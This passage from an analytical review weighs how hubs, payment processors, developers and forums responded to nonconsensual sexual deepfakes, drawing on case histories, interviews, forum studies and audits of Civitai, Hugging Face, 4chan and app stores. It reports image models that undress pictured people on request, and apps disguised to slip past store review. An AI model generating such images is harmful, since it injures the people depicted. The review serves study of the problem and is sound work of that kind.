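In June 2023 Hugging Face adopted a list of restricted content, including sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. But hubs would generally rather make a model harder to use than delete it. They can turn off the demonstration on its page, hide it from search results, or require visitors to log in. GitHub imposed a login requirement on a face-swap program in 2018 and seems to have dropped it the following year. Hugging Face also lets uploaders require people to give contact details and agree to a contract before downloading a model. Since nobody checked those details, Gorwa and Veale suspect this step was more "friction theatre" than prevention.

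Hugging Face has also promoted licences that restrict use. Ordinary open-source licences mostly govern how people copy and share software, but OpenRAIL licences also forbid certain uses, such as making realistic pictures of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. Stable Diffusion came with an early OpenRAIL licence. The share of Hugging Face models with one rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later.

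Such a licence is appealing because its conditions can still apply after every later modification of a model. If someone fine-tunes the model and posts the result in breach of the terms, the hub can cite the breach as a reason to remove it. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader, citing a ban on "political activities" in the licence of the underlying software. Gorwa and Veale worry about this case because the model could have served legitimate satire, and because it was unclear whether officials were behind the removal request.

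They see several limits to the approach. The maker of a model has no duty to enforce its licence, so the hub usually has to. Moderators must then decide what counts as "realistic" in a synthetic nude. A hub also notices a breach mainly when somebody posts the modified model there, while most misuse of a downloaded file happens in private. And the licence doesn't settle whether the base model should have been uploaded. For a planned halt, then, a restrictive licence gives a hub grounds to act but is of little use if the hub is unwilling.

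### Civitai's years of criticism

Civitai opened in late 2022 and let people browse models by looking at sample pictures, which made it much easier for beginners to use than Hugging Face. By August 2023 it had tens of thousands of models and perhaps 25 to 30 million visits a month, but reportedly fewer than ten employees. Staff admitted to users that they had copied their terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". When an artist objected to a model that imitated his style, staff emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation.

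In mid-2023 the company tightened its rules to ban sexual or suggestive images of real people. Human moderators checked new images from a model of a real person only if the uploader had tagged the model as representing one. Gorwa and Veale also describe a problem that tagging would not have solved. Users could combine one of the site's models for making pornography with a model of a particular person, and neither file had to break the rule by itself. Users complained about removals, and one spent an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked in case they disappeared.

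In November 2023, 404 Media found that people were using Civitai's "bounties", rewards for making a requested model, to commission deepfakes of celebrities, influencers and at least one private citizen, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. On 5 December, 404 Media reported that OctoML, whose service generated pictures for Civitai's users, had discussed internally that some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography".

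Both companies reacted within days. Civitai blocked requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, though 404 Media could still produce sexual images of others. It also began automatically steering requests with mature themes away from depicting children, and had done so for more than 1.4 million pictures by that same evening. OctoML introduced a filter that blocked all sexual pictures, then ended its relationship with Civitai. OctoML's staff had known about the problem before the article appeared, so the company was probably responding more to the publicity than to the problem itself.

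Losing OctoML disabled the site only briefly, if at all. Civitai asked its users to complain to OctoML and said it was looking for a supplier "who believes in the open source way". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that by the next morning Civitai had announced a possible replacement and told users sexual images might return as soon as the following day. The loss affected only pictures generated on the site, not those users made at home.

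By April 2024 Civitai had accepted a series of rules and safeguards. That month it launched Vault, private storage that gave members a way around its removals, because they could keep a model there even after Civitai had deleted it from public view.

### Why card payments mattered more

In April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money with it. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to payment processors, the companies that handle card transactions. Civitai told users that "some things have to change in order to continue operating".

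Despite these concessions, the site announced on May 19 that it would suspend card payments from May 23. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, users could no longer start memberships or buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating pictures, after that date. The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness. Earlier rules had depended on how people used such a model, which moderators could rarely see. The new rule applied to the file itself, whether or not the uploader intended anything sexual.

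The payment processors had more influence than journalists or researchers because they controlled the company's income. Civitai had raised about $5 million from investors in 2023, but each picture generated on the site cost it money, which it recovered by selling Buzz and memberships. A processor can also act with only days' notice and without proving anything in court.

A payment processor is also harder to replace than a computing supplier. Many firms rent out graphics chips, but most card payments run over a few networks whose rules bind every payment processor. A new processor would therefore probably have made similar demands. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and generating pictures, faced the same pressure that summer, so Civitai's trouble was not just the result of one unusually strict firm.

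New laws may account for part of the change. Civitai cited regulation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Take It Down Act had passed the House of Representatives weeks before. The processors may have had the same laws in mind. The case shows that a threat to revenue can force a small company to act quickly, but it doesn't show how far processors would have gone if legislators had taken no interest.

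### The complaint about lawful adult work

Users objected throughout that these measures also restricted lawful pornography. After OctoML introduced its filter, Civitai's generator refused to generate a nude woman even when the request named nobody. A community manager predicted that the filter would also block "perfectly safe images". One user claimed that 90% of the site was sexual material, which conflicts with the chief executive's figure of less than 20% rated "PG-13 or above". Much of the sexual material presumably showed people who do not exist.

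Defenders of broad restrictions can reply that a hub can't tell the two uses apart by looking at files. An artist can use a pornographic model to draw invented adults, and someone else can combine the same model with one of a former girlfriend. Some pornographic models were also objectionable on their own. 404 Media found that people had trained many of them, without consent, on pictures from Reddit communities, including some where members posted photographs of themselves. Mostaque made a similar argument about children, that two kinds of material can each be acceptable in a model but dangerous together.

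This reply justifies caution about realistic sexual models, but not most of the April 2025 list, because a picture of an invented adult under hypnosis exposes no real person. Payment processors have their own reputations and legal risks to consider, and no obvious reason to choose the rules that would best protect victims. Overbroad rules also make a halt harder, because they give people with lawful interests a reason to help save whatever is about to be removed.

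### Where the banned models went

Civitai's users began organising an archive on Discord earlier that May, when the company first indicated that the processors would force it to change its rules. They sped up after Civitai announced the ban on models of real people. The company had promised uploaders "a short period of time" before deletion. This was considerate to people with harmless models, but it also gave the archivists time to work. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

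Hugging Face's 2023 rules already restricted content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. On a plain reading, the rules covered many of these models, but the archivists uploaded thousands anyway. The payment processors' pressure on Civitai had not changed what Hugging Face would look for on its own site.

With the move, casual visitors lost the easiest way to find and try the models. Civitai had displayed large sample pictures beside each model and let people generate new ones without installing anything. Users comparing the two sites in early 2023 had complained that on Hugging Face they couldn't see what a model produced. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily". We can't tell from file counts alone whether it did.

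Tensor.Art was one of the easier alternatives until July 2025, when it announced that it was "temporarily" restricting models and posts involving pornography or real celebrities. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators of such models were running out of easy places to host them. Moving to another site that needs card payments offers little protection, because card processors can impose the same rule there. An archive that only stores files needs far less money than a site that generates pictures for its visitors, so this pressure is less likely to affect it.

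## Interviews and forum studies: what developers and users said and did

Reporters can often see where a group went after a ban, but they seldom learn why it moved. To find the reasons, researchers have interviewed people who work on deepfake software and read what users wrote to one another. Like the case histories, both methods miss most of the people who quit.

### Eleven people on one open-source project

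In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people who worked on or used one face-swap program. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics. Its first leader had copied the original face-swap code from Reddit to GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it. One leader posted the interview invitation on the project's chat server. All eleven were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and had spent a median of two years with the project. Some wrote code or moderated discussions, while others were hobbyist or professional users.

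The sample is small and probably skews toward people who followed the project's rules, since those who broke them had little reason to volunteer. Widder and colleagues caution that people may not act as they say they do in interviews, and that open-source projects vary widely.

The interviewees kept returning to the project's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). It lets anyone use the code for any purpose, a right free-software advocates call "Freedom 0", and requires anyone who publishes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) calls the resulting loss of control "kind of the point" of such licences. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, lamented that he could not control what people did with the program. Changing it would take the agreement of many past contributors, some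 of them anonymous, or a complete rewrite of the code. But the interviewees did not seriously want to change it. A moderator said that giving up open source would "kill the project", which relied on free help and ideas from outsiders.

Many also thought deepfakes were inevitable. They reasoned that the first face-swap code was already everywhere, so stopping work would only delay the technology. One leader accepted that somebody had probably used the program to try to influence an election, but said that person would otherwise have found a competing program just as easily. He also believed deepfakes were coming "whether or not I participated".

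This argument is weaker than the interviewees assumed. The leaders were trying to make face-swapping easier and more realistic, and to the extent that they succeeded, anyone who had to use a competitor would have had a worse tool. They also dismissed delay as a failure, when it may be all that a halt can achieve. Their point about coordination was better. As Widder and colleagues put it, stopping the technology altogether would require many volunteers, companies and states to want the same thing without anyone to organise them. A maintainer who quits can't be sure that the others will too.

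Some interviewees compared the program to paint or Photoshop, arguing that nobody blames the makers of those for an offensive picture. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke sorts the interviewees' defences into four arguments and asks whether they are "comforting fictions". One interviewee, who had his own doubts, thought a technical restriction would stop many people who wanted pornography, because they "just want the end result" and only very good programmers could remove the restriction.

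The one rule the leaders did enforce strictly was that they would not help anyone make pornography, and they banned people who asked. They applied the rule even where the person in the video might have consented. One leader explained that he could not tell a willing spouse from a neighbour's child. Some interviewees privately thought it acceptable to make NCII as long as nobody shared it. In practice, the rule affected only people who were open about what they wanted. One leader admitted that people making pornography were "not going to tell us". Another sometimes saw evidence of pornographic use in crash reports, but overlooked it because the reports helped him improve the software.

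After press coverage linked the project to NCII, Google removed it from search results and GitHub put it behind a login page. One leader said the project's public statements were a response to this pressure. He also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page. The leaders felt it was unfair that a rival project linked directly to a porn site, apparently without facing the same restrictions. The description fits DeepFaceLab, which GitHub seems not to have pressed about its links until 2024.

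Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts "are having clear effects", but their evidence is mainly that users thought its leaders were doing all they could. Nobody counted how many people gave up on making NCII after the leaders turned them away.

### Consent and technical help on MrDeepFakes

People the project turned away could ask on MrDeepFakes instead. Timmerman and colleagues collected about 5,200 threads from its forum, dating from February 2018 to August 2021, and about 1,200 from an incomplete archive of the banned Reddit forum. To learn what members thought, they read 148 threads in MrDeepFakes' general discussion section and sorted the opinions by theme. They also advertised paid interviews. The advertisement got more than 250 views, but only one person gave an interview.

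Members disagreed about consent, even though the site existed mainly to host NCII. A vocal group thought it was wrong to make pornographic deepfakes of people without their consent. Others argued that a fake video harms nobody, that deepfakes are only a newer kind of photo editing, or that they would be flattered to appear in one. One poster said they made pornography "because thats what people want" and claimed to be "just in it for the tech and learning".

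Members had no such dispute about fraud. Everyone who discussed using deepfakes to deceive people opposed it, and some favoured limiting the technology for that reason. Their opposition was partly self-interested, because they expected fraud to bring tighter laws. The objections to NCII seem to have had little effect on requests, since 98.5% of the threads requesting a deepfake were for sexual material. It is unclear whether the objectors made sexual deepfakes themselves or came only for technical advice.

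Technical help was the largest topic on both forums, accounting for 49% of threads on Reddit and 42% on MrDeepFakes, where it also drew 60% of the comments. Reddit had mixed everything in one stream, but MrDeepFakes had separate sections for guides, software and questions. In other sections, members exchanged trained models and "facesets", which are collections of pictures of one person's face for training. Timmerman and colleagues found 455 people named in the section for celebrity facesets, about two-thirds of them women. A ready-made set spared a beginner some of the most tedious work. Mainstream sites offered little comparable help. A search for DeepFaceLab on the programmers' question site Stack Overflow returned fifteen questions, only six of them answered.

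Almost 93% of the people who posted on MrDeepFakes wrote ten posts or fewer, and 78% posted about only one kind of topic. The forum therefore depended on a few regulars to keep its knowledge available to a changing crowd of beginners. Timmerman and colleagues did not study who answered questions or why, which would have helped in judging whether pressure on those regulars could work.

Members who expected to be banned everywhere except MrDeepFakes were probably too pessimistic. The project in Widder's study ran its own message board and chat server, often with more than 500 people online at once, open to anyone who kept pornography out of the discussion. Both studies cover roughly the same period, so someone with a lawful interest had at least one alternative, although it served the users of only one program and may have been hard to find while Google was hiding the project.

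The market for commissions also grew. The Reddit forum averaged about seven requests a month for paid deepfakes, whereas MrDeepFakes had 70 threads in its paid-request section in August 2021. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the hobby was still new when Reddit banned the forum. Buyers and sellers usually settled terms in private messages, so nobody knows how many of the 70 threads led to a sale.

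### Teachers and makers on 4chan

By 2025 much of the activity had moved from face-swap programs to image models. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined how people learned to use these models. The team collected 282,154 comments from a long-running discussion on 4chan, where almost everyone posts anonymously, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. Both sets run from 9 June to 21 November 2025. The team analysed only text and did not view the images.

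Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, and the team used these to train a program that labelled the rest. The labels describe comments, not people, and one comment can have several:

- Makers post generated images or answer requests for them.
- Teachers share guides and files, or help people who ask for them.
- Requesters ask for images, files or information.
- Socializers chat and react to what others post. They account for most of the comments.
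- Veterans have a username or show that they know the group's history.
- Promoters advertise nudify apps, mainly on Reddit.

Teachers wrote only 3,659 comments, or 1.3% of the total, but Medeiros and colleagues argue that teachers are essential to producing new makers. Their evidence comes from 391 people they could follow over time because those people used a name. Of these, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of those had first appeared in some other role. Forty of the 71, or 56%, had dealt with a teacher before posting their first image. In one exchange, a user asked for a guide to training a model, a teacher supplied a saved copy, and the user later posted a first image.

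The figure of 40 in 71 is hard to interpret because Medeiros and colleagues do not report how many of the other 219 named users, who never posted an image, had also dealt with a teacher. If it was about half, contact with a teacher would hardly help predict who becomes a maker. Even if makers had more contact with teachers, that could be because frequent posters run into more people of every kind, or because someone who has already decided to make images is likely to ask for help. Named users wrote only about 4% of the comments and may not be typical.

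Medeiros and colleagues suggest that 56% may be an underestimate, because they could not count people who were already makers when the data began. But leaving those people out could bias the percentage in either direction. An experienced maker who chatted before posting an image would also look like a new one. The 31 new makers with no recorded contact may still have learned from a teacher's work, since someone linked the same guides at the start of each new thread.

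We can be more confident about how the teaching was organised. The guides gave instructions and pointed to models and to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women. Many guides had gone offline by the time Medeiros and colleagues submitted their paper, but members kept copies and supplied them on request, so newcomers could still learn from guides whose writers had left.

Newcomers also had a reason to learn, because they rarely got images by asking. Medeiros and colleagues report that 96.3% of 26,523 requests got no reply containing an image or a resource. Only 62 of 17,702 requests to make an image succeeded. The true success rate is probably higher, because about 42% of the image requests got some kind of reply, a maker could have posted the result without linking it to the request, and the labelling program missed many actions. The paper also describes 100 to 200 image requests in most months, which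 is hard to reconcile with 17,702 over five and a half months, or more than 3,000 a month.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, give another reason not to rely too heavily on the 96.3%. They studied 4chan's board for adult requests from late January to early March 2026, after the group that Medeiros and colleagues followed had moved there. They describe a working exchange in which a small core of producers fulfils requests, the busiest of them having made 780 items. They also report that this core cultivates new producers, which supports the emphasis on teachers.

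Medeiros and colleagues propose disrupting the teachers as one way to reduce the supply of NCII. This is plausible because there are few teachers and others need their work. Success would depend on how quickly others replaced them, and neither study tracked what happened after a teacher left.

### The rise after Civitai's ban

Medeiros and colleagues also suggest that Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025 pushed some sharing onto 4chan. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose in July and August. But the archive they used begins on 9 June, after the ban, so they had no pre-ban level for comparison. It also covers only 22 days of June, so if the monthly figures are simple totals, steady activity would appear to rise by about 40% from June to July.

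In July, a commenter wrote that people had been making private replacements since Civitai banned celebrity LoRAs, but that models of two women could not be found anywhere. So some of the work had moved, but the ban had also left at least one user without models they wanted. A rise in mentions may partly reflect people looking for models they had lost.

### What users thought of the law

The users whom Medeiros and colleagues cite knew about the Take It Down Act and were not very worried about it. In October 2025 one asked whether anybody had been arrested. Another replied that nobody had, and that people were still posting celebrity deepfakes every day. A third argued that such images were legal in Britain for the time being. Medeiros and colleagues reworded these comments to protect the commenters' identities, and they do not count how many users felt this way. Websites also did not have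 to remove NCII until May 2026, so users were dismissing a law they had hardly seen enforced.

Some of them were more careful than this attitude suggests. Veteran users moved what they considered more extreme material to private groups on an encrypted messaging app, and one said the law did not technically cover sharing there. According to another user, a skilled maker of LoRAs shared them only through a peer-to-peer system because he was American. The law changed where these people shared their work, but they apparently kept making it.

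Members of MrDeepFakes had seemed more anxious several years earlier, when far fewer laws restricted deepfakes. Some wondered whether they could be punished just for watching, and many expected a ban eventually. Others replied that open-source tools would survive any ban as long as developers kept working on them.

### Which motives responded to pressure

*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) is a study of why people make sexual content with AI. Medeiros and colleagues summarise it as finding a broad range of motives. The forum studies and interviews suggest that pressure affected some of these motives much more than others.

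Concern for reputation produced the clearest response. It helped lead the project in Widder's study to write and enforce rules. Professional deepfake creators labelled their work as fake, and some preferred to call it "synthetic media" to avoid the association with pornography. One of the project's leaders said that he would not feel particularly bad if somebody misused the program, but that it would bother him if the result went viral with the program's name attached. Such pressure depends on having a name that can be damaged, so it has little effect on an anonymous 4chan user, who can earn praise for an image without risking embarrassment.

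On Reddit, nudify apps gave users free credits for recruiting customers, and two-thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link. In October 2025 the company behind the most popular app changed its terms so that it could end rewards and remove credits. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits, though some users switched to other apps. This suggests that the rewards motivated promoters, but we don't know why the company changed its terms, so it isn't evidence of how the company responds to pressure.

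Technically curious people followed the rules of whichever place let them learn. Their motive ought to be the easiest to redirect, since a film effect can be as interesting to build as a pornographic video, and some did accept a forum with no pornography. But the MrDeepFakes poster who was there for "the tech" made whatever viewers wanted, and the leader who read crash reports cared more about fixing bugs than about what the user had been making.

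Sexual interest seems to have responded least to bans, filters and scandal. People kept posting thousands of requests on 4chan, although very few succeeded. Most requesters seem to have lacked the skill to make the images themselves, which probably held them back more than any rule did.

Hostility to censorship may have grown under pressure. Members of MrDeepFakes blamed the press for driving them off the large platforms, and one of Widder's interviewees thought regulation would "hamstring" developers like him while others carried on. But the project's leaders did what GitHub asked. People who denounce restrictions may comply when a platform can take away something they value.

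### Self-governance and what happened to it in copies

One of the project's leaders gave the best argument for letting developers govern themselves. He said that building strict limits into the program would make things worse, because somebody would fork it and everyone would switch to the fork, which would have no ethical guidelines or moderators. By leaving out strict limits, the project could keep those users where its leaders could discourage misuse and ban people who asked for help with it.

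His colleagues' comments strengthen the argument. Anyone can copy the code, but a copy does not come with an expert to answer questions. A volunteer can withhold that help without a new law or licence, and doing so fits open-source values because nobody is entitled to another person's free labour. If most beginners need a teacher, as Medeiros and colleagues believe, refusing to help might prevent a lot of harm.

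This would work only if every capable teacher refused. People on MrDeepFakes and 4chan were happy to help, and users who didn't mention their purpose could get help from the project itself. The project never added the filter, so the leader's prediction about forks was never tested. If the interviewee who favoured restrictions was right that most misusers would make little effort, many of them might have stayed with the official version or given up.

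Restrictions that developers built in, such as DeepNude's watermark and Stable Diffusion's safety filter, often did not last once other people had the software. In Widder's study, the restriction came later. The code came from a forum devoted to pornography, and later leaders built a community around their copy that banned the subject. That ban covered only their own forum and chat server, and the many other projects based on the same original code had no obligation to follow it. The GPL does bind anyone who publishes a modified version of the program, but it protects the freedom to use the program for any purpose.

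Reddit's moderators and MrDeepFakes had at least claimed to have a rule against targeting private individuals, but that rule did not last either. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied has no such rule. They estimate that 56% of the sexual images and videos there showed people who were not celebrities. The estimate is rough, because the program that identified celebrities was right about 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. Better tools also explain part of the change. Few private individuals have enough footage online to train an early face-swap program, but some tools now need only one photograph.

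## Counts and audits: what stayed available after the bans

Forum posts show what people wanted and who helped them get it. To find out how much was still available after a site or store banned it, researchers have either counted what a hub holds or tested services as an ordinary customer would.

Researchers count a hub's models with a crawler, a program that requests the public listings and saves each one's tags, upload date and download total. They don't have to run a model or generate any images. But a crawler can't reach models that people share privately, and download totals don't show what anyone did with the files. A model uploaded two years ago has also had more time to be deleted than one uploaded last month, so a graph of surviving models by upload date exaggerates growth.

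A customer test shows what a service will do for a stranger, regardless of its rules. The tester usually uploads a computer-generated picture of a woman who doesn't exist and asks the service to undress her. The result depends heavily on which services the tester picks and doesn't show how many real customers make the same request.

### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, crawled Civitai's listings up to December 2024, about five months before the site banned models of real people. They found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model.

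The team then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux (a newer family of open image models) on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of them reproduced a real person, and 96% of those people were women. Few makers advertised a sexual purpose. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude". Civitai's rules at the time allowed a model of a real person as long as the sample pictures were not suggestive, so makers had good reason to leave such tags off.

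Some of the subjects were not well known. One woman whose likeness someone had tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some makers said they had trained a model on as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. A maker who kept the pictures and the base model can therefore remake a deleted model of a real person with little work.

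A small group of accounts uploaded many of the models. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one, while one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most prolific makers, which seems sensible, although a banned user can open another account. Cutting off the makers' income would achieve little, because tips for all of these models came to roughly $1,500. The card processors that pressed Civitai in 2025 had power over the site's revenue but not the makers' earnings.

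Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44% of the new Flux LoRAs in the team's sample depicted real people. Deletions may account for some of the apparent growth, but probably not for a sudden jump in one month. If Flux caused the jump, one company's release expanded the hobby more than hobbyists could have on their own.

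Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar count in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They crawled 231,252 Civitai models, of which 221,304 were add-ons such as LoRAs, and classed about 15% of the add-ons, or roughly 33,000, as copies of real individuals. The two studies used different labels, but both relied on makers or the site to apply them, so they would miss many of the same mislabelled models.

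Wagner and Cetinic also collected records of 40.6 million pictures that users posted on Civitai. The share that the site rated unsuitable for a general audience rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai tightened its rules on real people twice in that period. Most of the pictures presumably show invented people, whom those rules didn't cover, and the automated rating tools make more mistakes with pictures of women. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the chief executive's claim that less than a fifth of the site's material was rated PG-13 or above.

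These crawls ended before the May 2025 ban, but they help gauge the size of the archive that users made when the ban came. Hawkins and colleagues had found just under 200 models of real people on Hugging Face, excluding rarely downloaded ones. The archivists added more than 5,000, about one for every seven "Celebrity" models on Civitai in December 2024. Civitai had probably gained thousands more by May, so by a simple count the best-documented archiving effort saved a small minority of the models.

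The archive may have saved a much larger share of use than of files. The 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for nearly 10% of the downloads. An archivist who started with the most popular models could preserve most of what people wanted with a fraction of the files, and many people already had copies on their home computers from earlier downloads.

### Videos on MrDeepFakes

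The MrDeepFakes figures that NPR reported come from another crawl, described in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han et al., 2025). The site had 43,000 videos, about 11 for each person depicted, and they averaged 35,000 views each. These counts don't measure the number of viewers, since one person may watch many times.

Drawing on this work, Ding and colleagues report that most customers in the site's growing market for paid requests were commissioning sexual deepfakes. The crawl would miss any video that a maker delivered to a customer but never posted. Private individuals may appear most often in custom work, because few strangers would search for them.

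### The suppliers these activities share

Ding and colleagues mapped 11 kinds of technology, from training data to payment processors. They drew on more than a hundred published sources, mostly journalism and earlier research, so the map shows connections that somebody has already noticed. Its main use here is to show where unrelated groups depend on the same companies.

| Activity | Where it is stored or run | How users find it | How money changes hands |
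|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake videos on MrDeepFakes | Outside service providers, one of which withdrew in 2025 | Search engines; a link from DeepFaceLab's page | Cryptocurrency, tokens, private commissions |
| Models of real people | Civitai, then Hugging Face; home computers | The hubs' own search; forum guides | Mostly free, with small tips |
| Nudify services | Amazon or Cloudflare for most websites in one audit | Search engines, advertisements, referral links, app stores | Cards, cryptocurrency, purchases through Apple and Google |
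| Grok on X | The company's own service | X itself; app stores | X subscriptions |

Search engines directed users to both deepfake video sites and nudify services. In 6,000 Google searches that combined a public figure's name with the word "deepfake", 99.69% returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. Google also provided the sign-in button for 53 of the 85 nudify websites that Indicator audited. A nudify app that advertised at the top of MrDeepFakes was on sale in Apple's and Google's app stores.

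Advertising and referrals bring in many customers. The research firm Graphika found that 34 nudify services had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, according to Ding and colleagues. YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026), a machine-written summary of research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

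Models of real people are the exception, because their makers mostly give them away and don't need advertising, and anyone with a copy can run it at home. Once people have downloaded a model, the hub is the only company in the table whose decision would affect them, and it could only make the next model harder to find.

### Ready-made tools on Hugging Face

Besides storing models, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small programs, usually written by users, that let visitors try a model in a web browser. The programs run on computers that Hugging Face provides, so visitors need no skill or graphics card.

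Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, audited these tools for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produced pictures or video. They found that only 3% had a check on the finished picture and none had a check on the user's request. The sample was nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent to Hugging Face two days after the audit was published. A missing check doesn't prove that a tool will make nude images, because the underlying model may be unable to.

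They tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest. They gave each model a computer-generated picture of a person and asked it once, without trying to trick it, to undress them. Seven returned an undressed version. The sample is small, but these were the tools a visitor would see first. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) contrasts them with ChatGPT and Gemini, which she says refuse such requests. This overstates the difference a bit, since Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used both to put women into bikinis.

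Bouchaud and Semenzin also measured demand. They published their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize someone in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognizable person. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others involved real people rather than computer-generated ones.

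I doubt the 73% is a lower bound, though they call it one because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual uses. To protect privacy, they didn't record who sent each request, and someone who gets an error while trying to undress a person in a photograph may well reword the request and try again. So a few persistent users could account for many of the 1,081. The experiment is good evidence that people bring such requests to ordinary-looking tools, but weaker evidence of what share of users do.

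The hub could run a similar test itself. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, propose checking whether a Space keeps the face from the original picture in an explicit result, to distinguish undressing a particular person from making lawful pornography of an invented one. AI Forensics reports that a prototype identified Spaces on Hugging Face that undress particular people. Gorwa and Veale had found that hubs mostly judge a model by its maker's stated intention because capability is harder to assess. Capability now looks much easier to assess for tools that run on the hub's own computers.

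### Three tests of the app stores

Apple and Google review every app before they offer it, and both had rules against sexual apps of this kind well before 2026. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, tested those rules three times that year. It published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* in October.

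| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How testers found apps | Searches for "nudify" and similar terms, plus a list from CNBC | 7 search terms, first 10 results | 14 search terms, first 15 results |
| Accounts | Not described | New, with no history | Four for a fictional boy of 13 |
| Apps that could undress someone | 55 at Google, 47 at Apple, 38 of them in both | 20 at Google, 18 at Apple | 135 in total |
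| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

Each download figure is the all-time total for a particular set of apps, so the figures don't show that nudify apps declined in the spring and then grew elevenfold by autumn. The total fell between January and April because the testers had a different set of apps. Apple and Google had removed dozens from the first set, and the second search found others.

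The October search was also much broader, and included general phrases such as "AI photo editor", which bring up popular apps that most people install for other reasons. If one of these apps could also undress a photograph, all of its downloads went into the total. Ding and colleagues report Indicator's estimate for all dedicated nudify services as a little over $36 million, less than a hundredth of the October revenue figure. To measure a trend, the Project would have to repeat the same searches at regular intervals and count only new downloads.

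The tests are more useful for showing what share of apps failed and what happened to particular ones. In April, about 40% of the apps that came up in each store could undress someone or show her scantily clad. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper from Cornell and Georgetown in which 109 of 155 face-swap apps could make nude images and 16 more blocked only some attempts. Publicity had some effect, since two apps that had produced nudes in January produced nothing more revealing than bikini images in April. The stores also removed apps after each investigation. Apple removed 27 or 28 of the January apps and Google removed 31. In April, Apple removed 15 and Google removed 7.

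Removing an app from a store only stops new installations. In October the Tech Transparency Project found that removed apps still worked on its test phones.

### Apps that hide from testers

Some operators prepared for inspection by disguising their apps. On 2 November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as tools such as pet-photo editors and language tutors. According to Clubic's *Des applications IA cachaient des outils de deepfakes sexuels*, each app, once installed, sent the phone's location, language and an identifying code to the operators' server, which sent back either an innocent or an explicit version. The researcher who analysed the code suspects that the explicit version went to people who had tapped one of the network's advertisements on Facebook or Instagram.

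Apple's reviewers and any watchdog that found the app by searching the store would have seen a program for dressing up cats. The customer tests described above therefore probably undercount apps disguised like this one.

International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that 27 of the apps were on Google Play in September, with over 350,000 combined downloads. Google had removed most of them before WIRED contacted it, and Apple then removed 19. Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts. It had already banned the Hong Kong company that WIRED linked to the network in 2025, but the company kept buying advertisements by other means. At one point the operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week.

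### Grok, a model with an owner

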